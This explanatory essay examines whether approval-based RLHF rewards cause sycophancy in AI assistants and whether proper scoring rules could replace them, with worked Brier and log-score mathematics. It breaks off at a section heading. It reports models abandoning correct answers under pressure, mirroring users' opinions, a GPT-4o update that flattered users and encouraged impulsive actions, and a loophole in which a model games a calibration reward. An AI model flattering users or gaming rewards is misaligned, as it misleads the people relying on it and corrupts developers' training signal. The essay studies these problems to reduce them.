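# Replacing approval signals with proper scoring rules in assistant training

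## What approval rewards are and what would replace them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Part of their training rewards them for replies that people like. Several researchers suspect that this reward is partly why assistants tend to side with users who are wrong. One proposed remedy is to have assistants state probabilities and to reward them by how well those probabilities match the facts, using formulas called proper scoring rules.

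Suppose a user writes that they are certain India grew more rice than any other country in 2020, and asks the assistant to confirm. China grew more. In one reply, the assistant agrees warmly and describes India's rice-growing regions. In another, it says "I put this at 30%" and mentions that China usually has the larger harvest. A rater who has only a minute and no harvest statistics may well prefer the first reply because it is friendly and sounds confident. Anyone who later grades both replies against figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization will prefer the second. An answer of 5% would have been better than 30%, but the first reply amounts to giving a false claim a probability close to 100%.

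*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) includes an exchange in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user says this doesn't sound right. This is usually called sycophancy. The more specific term used here is agreement bias, which means moving towards what the user believes or wants to hear by more than the evidence justifies. A user's opinion is often evidence, and an assistant that never changed its answer would be no use to a user correcting a real mistake. Suppose everything else the assistant has to go on supports a 10% probability for the user's claim, and confident users are right often enough to justify raising it to 20%. A reply of 20% then shows no bias, while a reply of 60% shows a lot.

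### How companies train an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention both the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with scraps of what look like web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

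Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers to requests, using the same next-fragment prediction as pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million.

Then comes preference training, and with it approval. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving every reply a single number. In the usual version, if two replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

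P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these chances match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then takes over from the raters and scores the assistant's replies to new prompts. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's starting point. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, but that training still relies on what raters liked.

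An approval reward is a training reward based on how much people, or a model imitating them, like a reply. Truth affects the reward only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. They often do. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, a reply was more likely to be preferred if it was truthful, and also if it matched the user's views. But reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including replies that the reward model overrates by mistake. A developer can apply the same pressure without further training by sampling many replies to one prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of replies sampled as a way to adjust this pressure, since sampling more replies moves the selected one further into the extreme high end of the reward.

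The newest major part of assistant training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards the model if the answer passes. Tülu 3 used this on about 10,000 prompts as a finishing step. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made it the main part of training, though the final stage also used reward models for general preferences. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching a single model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

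No current assistant learns from approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's rewards, including "are the answers correct", whether they are safe, and "do users like them". OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Anthropic also uses human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

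### Rewards that depend on the facts

An outcome reward is a training reward computed from the correct answer or from what later happened, not from anyone's opinion of the reply. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers already uses outcome rewards, but a scoring rule would also take the model's confidence into account. The common form of checkable reward gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as well as knowledge, and "I don't know" scores the same as a confident error. Under such a reward, a model can become more accurate without getting better at indicating where it might be wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that this kind of reinforcement learning made models' confidence less trustworthy. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor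 but confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases, though the reward may not be the cause.

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what turned out to be true. High confidence earns a good grade if the claim is true and a bad grade if it is false, while a probability near the middle earns a middling grade either way. The rule is proper if people get the best grade, on average, by reporting exactly the probability they believe. Under a proper rule, someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely gets a worse grade on average by saying either 60% or 5%, and caution earns no credit in itself.

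Scores of this kind reward calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, a critique of a commercial classifier, gives the example of a spam filter. About 70% of the emails that the filter marks as 70% likely to be spam should be spam. A good score also requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the claims that turn out true. If half the claims in a batch are true, an assistant that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which claims are true. Molas also warns that calibration depends on the questions as well as on the model, which applies to assistants as much as to spam filters. A model with well-calibrated probabilities on one company's mail can have badly calibrated ones on another's.

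A proper scoring rule can't score a probability until the question is resolved, meaning settled as true or false. The resolver is the person, model, data source or rule that decides which. For the rice question, the resolver could be the Food and Agriculture Organization's published table, and resolution takes a minute. "This business plan will work" can't be resolved until someone specifies what counts as working, and by when.

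Preference training already uses a proper scoring rule. The standard method trains a reward model to predict which reply a rater will pick, and grades its predicted probabilities against the rater's choice using the log score, one of the rules the proposal would use. The proposal would keep the statistics much the same but grade predictions against something other than a rater's choice.

### The strong form and the weak form

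The strong form of the proposal replaces approval rewards with scores. Pretraining and instruction tuning could stay as they are, but no reward after them would depend on whether anybody liked a reply. Flattery would no longer earn a reward for approval, but training would also lose everything else that approval teaches. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and gives the example of a user who has a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply tells the user to stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and some rest. Most people would want the second, but the replies contain few claims, if any, that a resolver could mark true or false. A developer who followed the strong form would have to teach good manners another way, perhaps through instruction tuning alone.

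The weak form keeps approval and adds scores, in one of two ways. A developer can add a score to the approval reward for the same reply. The model then gets the most reward by compromising, so it still has an incentive to shade its answer towards the user's view, by an amount that depends on the weights. OpenAI's withdrawn update illustrates how adding one signal can weaken the influence of another. Alternatively, the developer can use scores alone wherever a question resolves and approval everywhere else. This removes the incentive to shade answers on resolvable questions but leaves it in place on the rest.

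As of December 2026, no developer has publicly described a general assistant trained on the strong form, though some may have tried, since the leading companies do not publish their full training methods. The closest example is Jev, the classifier that Molas criticised. Almeida (2026), who had earlier worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT, announced it in September in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. The paper presents a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions as an alternative to both human feedback and checkable answers. Jev reads ordinary text and picks from a list of outputs that the customer has defined in advance, attaching a probability to each, but it writes no prose. It is a useful precedent for the reward but a poor one for an assistant, because helping the panicking presenter takes more than picking from a list.

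Published experiments with the weak form are mostly small and mostly use questions with known answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a score for stated confidence to the usual point for a correct answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several confidence rewards using a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and a set of mathematics problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses models with up to 14 billion parameters, again on problems with a single final answer. These models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

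### Six premises

The strong form of the proposal depends on six claims. The weak form can do with fewer, but a developer who scores only resolvable questions relies more heavily on the claim that honesty spreads to the others.

1. Approval rewards are a substantial cause of agreement bias. If the habit comes mainly from pretraining, where the model has read millions of polite conversations, then removing approval would remove little of it. Scores might still help, but as a treatment for a problem with some other origin.

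2. A proper score removes the gain from shading a report towards the user. This is the most mathematical of the six, and it holds only for the score itself. Any approval left in the total reward brings some of the gain back. There is a practical catch as well. Because users are sometimes right, a score teaches the model to defer as much as the users in training deserve, and real users may deserve more or less.

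3. Developers can train models on such scores without losing accuracy. The worry is a loophole. A model that chooses its own answer and then rates it can write nonsense, rate it at 0%, and collect full marks for honesty. *CALIBER* (2026) keeps a separate reward for correct answers for this reason, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* contains a proof that a correctness reward combined with a suitable score favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. The loophole is narrower when the claim comes from the user, as in the rice example, since the model cannot swap it for an easier one.

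4. Enough of an assistant's work can be turned into resolvable questions. Harvest statistics are easy. A cover letter is much harder, and so is advice about leaving a job, which may contain a few checkable claims surrounded by judgement and tact.

5. Honesty learned on those questions carries over to the rest. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, give some reason for doubt. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked real accuracy. In other domains they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer, which is no protection against an error that the model makes every time.

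6. Neither the model nor anyone else can cheaply influence the resolution. Nobody will alter a national rice harvest to improve an assistant's score. But suppose a developer, short of resolvable questions, scores the assistant on whether users will say a month later that its advice helped. The resolver is now the user's opinion, and flattery pays again. Some predictions also change what they predict, as when a forecast that a shop will fail scares off its lender. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical relative of the strong form built around a system called Scientist AI, takes up this problem, known as performative prediction, among the objections to its safety argument.

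## Whether training on approval causes agreement bias

Researchers have tested the first premise, that approval rewards are a substantial cause of agreement bias, in two ways. Some have checked whether rewards are higher for agreement, and others have compared models before and after preference training. The two approaches give quite different impressions of how much approval matters, and both depend on distinguishing agreement bias from ordinary learning.

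### When following the user is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it isn't necessarily biased. To isolate the bias, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of the same claim under three conditions. The neutral prompt contained only some evidence. The third-party prompt added that somebody with a common first name believed the claim, and the user prompt said "I believe" instead. If a stranger's opinion is worth about as much as the user's, any extra movement towards the user's opinion, compared with the stranger's, is bias. All the claims concerned uncertain matters, such as how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether people in a given country would find it acceptable.

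Movement is measured as the change in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. All six off-the-shelf models with reported scores moved further in response to the user's opinion than to the stranger's. The difference ranged from 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. If the stranger's opinion had left both models at 50%, the user's would take Haiku to about 52% and Llama to about 76%. For GPT-4o mini, the stranger's opinion alone produced about four-fifths of the total shift. A test without the third-party condition would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

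This comparison can overstate the bias, because users often know more than a stranger about their own affairs, which would justify some excess agreement. It can also understate the bias. A prompt that mentions one person's opinion and no dissent may hint at what the user thinks, as Atwell and colleagues suspected, so the third-party condition may already contain some of the bias.

Their second measure checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. The model states how likely a claim X is before seeing the evidence E, and how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then fixes what the model ought to say after seeing the evidence:

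P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)].

Suppose a model gives X a 40% chance, and thinks evidence E is 60% likely if X is true and 30% likely if X is false. After learning E, it should give X a 57% chance. If it says 80% once the user has declared a belief in X, its error is 23 points. This measure doesn't require knowing whether X is true, so it is useful for moral questions. But the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so it counts even a justified shift towards a knowledgeable user as an error. In practice, the user's opinion changed the overall error only slightly, and for some models it reduced it. Models that had reacted too weakly to the evidence got closer to the correct probability when the user pushed them in the same direction, though they made that extra shift for no good reason.

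Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked how much it matters that a claim comes from the user. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that the models already answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a tempting wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, which agrees with *BASIL*. But they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's.

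In one condition, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, and never the user, would see the answer. This should have weakened the effect if the models were agreeing to please the user, but it made little difference. The result is good evidence about what the models are doing when they give way, but weaker evidence about how they came to do it. Training on approval could instil a general habit of going along with users that operates whether or not the user will see the answer.

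The same experiments show why making a model resist suggestions in general is a poor fix. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. In two smaller open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights (out of billions) that supported deference to users. This reduced deference and left general ability about the same, but the models also accepted fewer correct corrections from reliable sources. So part of what looks like flattery is an ability that an assistant needs to use a document or a search result, but with too much weight given to the user's word.

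### Three habits with one name

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least three habits, and approval could be responsible for some and not others.

One form of agreement bias is giving up a correct answer when challenged. In the SycEval benchmark, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces challenges that escalate from plain contradiction to invented citations. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Given what Shapira and colleagues found, some of that score probably reflects misplaced trust in fake evidence.

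Another form of agreement bias is mirroring users' opinions. In a set of questions by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports in philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored these descriptions would match the user's view about half the time.

The last is protecting the user's self-image. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise. A high score isn't always a fault, since people who ask for advice sometimes need reassurance.

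Giving up a correct answer is the only one of these habits that can be checked against an ordinary answer key, so it is the natural target for a proper scoring rule. Reducing it may not reduce the others. Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by factual deference, excessive praise of users' work and excessive validation of users' judgements, and found no consistent evidence of one.

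### Why approval could produce the bias

The best-known evidence for the idea that training on approval causes agreement bias is Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters favour replies matching the user's views. They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so adding more raters of the same kind would not solve the problem.

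Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised replies against the reward model. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes. But when they sampled several replies from an earlier model and kept the highest scorer, repetition of mistakes and agreement with wrong answers both decreased. They also noted that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They claimed that human preferences were part of the cause, and later writers have often repeated this claim in a stronger form.

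*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, whose first author is also Shapira, explains how both results can be true. The argument starts from the usual form of RLHF, with its penalty for drift from the starting model. With ideal training, the probability of each reply ends up proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimisation pressure. Now take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the share that agree before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing replies and m₀ the same average among the corrections. After training, the share that agree is

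p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak pressure, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. The trained model agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% and 7%. Training amplifies agreement that is already present, so a starting model that firmly rejects the false claim is largely protected. If corrections score higher, training reduces agreement instead. A large β can also reverse the result when one group contains a few replies with exceptionally high rewards, because the exponential weights those replies very heavily.

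A reward model turns a preference probability into a difference in scores, so the reward gap depends on the raters' preferences. If the model can represent those preferences exactly, the gap in mean reward between agreeing replies and corrections equals the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, averaged over all pairs with one of each. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of comparisons in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so crass that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so weak training would reduce agreement.

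The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. For each of several thousand prompts containing a user's doubt or suggested answer, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

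These figures support the mechanism but suggest its effect is limited, since the correction earned the higher reward on most prompts. The figures may also reflect style as well as agreement. The instruction to agree could have produced more encouraging or assertive prose, and reward models may score assertiveness highly for its own sake. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to favour replies that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. This matters for a proposal built on stated probabilities, because an assistant that says "I put this at 30%" can lose reward for sounding unsure, even when the rater has no preference for the user's claim.

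*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also derives a repair that keeps approval. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

(1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. In the example above the penalty is one point, and it returns the model to agreeing 30% of the time. It does nothing about that original 30%. The paper contains no training run with this penalty, though it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy. There is a practical difficulty too. The developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, and has to know which user beliefs are false. For those prompts, the developer already has most of what a proper scoring rule would require.

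### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which included a reward based on users' clicks. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version.

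The episode shows how approval can mislead developers as well as distort a model's training. Most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went with the users' approval, the same kind of signal it had used in the training reward.

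However, the case does not cleanly isolate the click reward as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company published no comparison with the click reward removed. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to refine training techniques and system prompts, which would make sense for almost any cause. The case does support the claim that a new approval signal, combined with other changes, can make a widely used assistant noticeably worse within a single update. It also suggests that a reward can limit sycophancy, since OpenAI says its main reward signal had been doing so.

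### Following the bias through training

Rewarding agreement may still add little to a model that already agrees. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much it adds in three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran SycEval, the opinion questions and ELEPHANT on each copy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

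| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Mirroring opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
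| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protecting self-image (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In the other five it lowered the score or left it unchanged, and the average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. Instruction tuning had much larger effects, raising the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. This suggests that models learn a good deal of their soothing manner by imitating examples of helpful replies. The opinion questions show a similar pattern, although Tülu 3 gained a further 7.2 points from preference training, the largest increase at that stage in the table.

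On SycEval, by contrast, the pretrained models did worst, perhaps because learning to continue documents does little to train a model to stand by its earlier answer. All three models did better after instruction tuning than after pretraining alone. SmolLM3, however, had done better still at an intermediate stage of training, which brought its rate down to 24.5% before instruction tuning raised it back up to 53.4%.

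Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't stop a model from echoing its users' politics. In the table, OLMo 3's largest increase in opinion mirroring, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in the stage that Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3's equivalent stage added only 1.5 points, so a large increase doesn't always follow such training.

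Yang and colleagues also scored the training data for sycophancy. Their rough measure was the difference between each model's internal activity when it chose the answer that agreed with the user and when it chose the other answer. Instruction-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in instruction tuning as in preference training. Within the preference data, the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three families. The preference data therefore did favour agreement, as Sharma and colleagues would expect, but this had little effect on the finished models. The measure is imperfect, since amplifying the activity it tracks made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but barely affected OLMo 3.

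These results do not settle the question. Large commercial models wrote a sizable part of the instruction-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training of their own. Some of the bias that appears at the instruction stage could therefore have been copied from an assistant that learned it from raters. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. In addition, all three developers ran their preference stage directly on recorded pairs. None of them used reinforcement learning against a separate reward model at that stage, or fed in clicks from millions of users, which is the setting in which OpenAI had problems. The models are also small, and a larger one might respond differently.

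### What would remain without approval

The two bodies of evidence are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Training on a reward that favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest should raise some scores and lower others, and the stage-by-stage figures fit this pattern. Approval can strengthen an existing bias, sometimes badly, and doesn't reliably remove one, but most of the measured bias in these open models comes from other sources.

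For those models, the copy saved after instruction tuning roughly shows what would happen if a developer stopped before preference training. On average it was as sycophantic as the preference-trained copy, and its score was at least 92% of the later copy's in every comparison. That percentage slightly understates the effect of preference training, because a model with no bias would still score about 50% on the opinion questions. Measured from 50%, stopping before preference training would have removed about 17% of Tülu 3's excess agreement, which is the strongest evidence on those questions that training on approval causes the bias. A reasonable guess for small open models is that nearly all the bias would remain without preference training, with a modest reduction in some kinds of opinion mirroring.

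Nobody outside the companies can quantify how much approval training contributes to agreement bias in the leading commercial assistants. The GPT-4o update suggests that a badly chosen approval signal can have a much larger effect than approval signals did in SmolLM3 or Tülu 3. But if a company removed approval from its final training, its model would still have the habits it learned in pretraining, plus any that its instruction data had picked up from earlier assistants. The strong form of the proposal leaves both pretraining and instruction tuning in place.

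So premise 1 holds only in a reduced form, and the proposal needs a different justification. Proper scores would mainly have to train out an existing bias, and removing the incentive to flatter would be only a small part of that. A small experiment in *BASIL* gives some reason to think a different reward can do this. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, without human ratings, to prefer whichever of two probabilities better fitted Bayes' rule. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.163 to 0.408. The shift towards a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.294, so the total fell by less, from 1.161 to 0.696. The experiment rewarded consistency with the model's own earlier numbers, which does not guarantee accuracy.

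## What a proper scoring rule rewards

A proper score depends on the facts, unlike a reward for consistency. Premise 2, that such a score removes the gain from shading a report towards the user's view, can mostly be shown with algebra.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described how weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" that graded them, because working out how a forecast would affect the grade was often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a grade that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", and thought stating forecasts as probabilities made one possible.

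### Why honesty gets the best average score

Suppose a user asserts a claim. After weighing everything, including the user's opinion, the model believes the claim with probability p = 0.3. Let q be the probability it reports, and let x be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The Brier score is (q − x)², and lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original figures are twice as large as the ones here.)

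With probability p the claim is true and the loss is (1 − q)². Otherwise the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can't change the last term, p(1 − p), by changing its report. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the smallest expected loss. In the example, the expected loss is 0.21 if the model reports 0.3 and 0.57 if it reports 0.9 to please the user. The difference, 0.36, is the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.3.

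*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The usual reward for a correct answer, one point for being on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. If a model assigns an event a probability of 0.3, its expected score is 0.7 whether it reports 0.3, 0.01 or 0.49, so the reward doesn't favor reporting the probability it actually assigns.

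Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. One gives the forecaster a score equal to the probability it reported for the actual outcome. Under this rule, the model in the example would expect 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q points, and would do best by reporting 0. The rule would discourage flattery here, but only by making the model overconfident in the other direction.

The honest forecast of 0.3 scores better than the flattering 0.9 only on average, over many questions. In the three cases out of ten where the user's claim is true, the flattering forecast gets a penalty of only 0.01, while the honest one gets 0.49. Levy (2025) makes the same point in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* with a fair die, where a single training step may give the most reward to a forecast that a six is certain.

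### The log score

The log score pays log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false. The expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its slope as q increases is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the best report is again q = p. With natural logarithms, an honest 0.3 costs 0.61 on average and a flattering 0.9 costs 1.64.

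The Brier and log scoring rules differ most when the reported probability is close to 0 or 1. If the model assigns probability 1 to the user's claim, its expected Brier loss is 0.7, but its expected log loss is infinite because the claim may be false.

There are infinitely many other proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery describe them using a curve that shows the average reward an honest forecaster would earn at each possible belief. For a proper rule, this curve never bends downwards, and each report corresponds to a straight line touching the curve at that report. For the Brier score the curve is −p(1 − p), which has a height of −0.21 at a belief of 0.3. The line touching the curve at 0.9 has a height of −0.57 at the same belief, which is what someone who believes 0.3 earns on average by reporting 0.9. Any curve of this shape yields a proper rule, and one with no straight stretches yields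 a strictly proper rule.

A developer's choice of proper scoring rule depends on what users do with the probabilities. Suppose each user acts on a claim if its probability is above some threshold. One might carry an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain, while another avoids a combination of medicines at a 1% risk of harm. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a result by Schervish that treats a proper score as a weighted total of the losses from such decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1 / (c(1 − c)), so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% one. This favours the log score for medical questions, although one confident error can then outweigh the rest of a training batch. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which scores an answer and its confidence together, used the Brier score partly because the paper's proof requires a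 bounded rule.

### What happens when approval is added

Now suppose the developer keeps some approval in the reward, and raters like a reply more the higher the probability it gives to the user's claim. The reward becomes

−(q − x)² + λq,

where λ is the weight on approval. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives a best report of q = p + λ/2, up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.2, the model that believes 0.3 should say 0.4. This costs it 0.01 in expected Brier loss and earns it 0.02 in approval.

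The trade increases total reward because the expected Brier score is nearly flat around the honest report. A shift of one percentage point worsens it by only 0.0001, while the gain in approval is proportional to the shift. Any positive λ therefore shifts the report, though halving λ halves the shift.

Under the log score, the best report q satisfies q − p = λq(1 − q). The table compares the two rules for the original belief and for a claim to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

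| Approval weight λ | Brier, belief 0.30 | Log, belief 0.30 | Brier, belief 0.02 | Log, belief 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The columns overstate the log score's advantage, since a developer could shrink the Brier shifts by multiplying the Brier score by a constant. Even then, the Brier score would allow the same shift at every belief, until the report reaches 1. Under the log score, a small λ moves the log odds by roughly λ, which makes little difference to the probability of a claim that the model is nearly sure is false. This favours the log score, because agreement with plainly false claims is probably the worst kind of agreement bias.

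Approval may also jump at a threshold, if raters mainly care whether the assistant takes their side. Suppose any report above 0.5 earns a fixed bonus. If a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.3, reporting 0.5 instead raises its expected Brier loss by 0.04, so any bonus above 0.04 makes it worthwhile to report a number just past 0.5. Under the log score, the bonus has to exceed about 0.08. The best report changes abruptly with the model's probability. With a Brier bonus of exactly 0.04, a model that assigns 0.29 should report 0.29, while one that assigns 0.31 should report slightly more than 0.5. A Brier bonus above 0.25 would be enough to make a model agree with a claim to which it assigns zero probability.

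Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed the human version of this problem. In his example, a mayor plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If her honest estimate is just below the mayor's threshold, an ordinary proper score won't stop her from exaggerating. Boutilier proved that the mayor can make honesty optimal only by subtracting from her score exactly what she gains from the decision. If the mayor knows that gain only to within δ, the possible exaggeration can grow with the square root of δ, which is much larger than δ when δ is small. In the Brier example, failing to subtract the last 0.01 of the bonus allows a shift of 0.1.

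For an assistant, subtracting the approval earned by the stated probability means removing that approval from the reward. Raters could still reward tone or clarity without distorting the probability, as long as their ratings didn't depend on it. A developer might try to ensure this by hiding the probability from raters, but they could often infer it from the surrounding prose.

Premise 2 therefore holds only when a proper score is used alone, which supports the version of the weak form that does not use approval on resolvable questions. The direction of the distortion depends on what raters like. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident replies. A bonus that rewarded only confidence would push an honest forecast of 30% down towards zero, away from the user's view.

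### When training does not maximise the average

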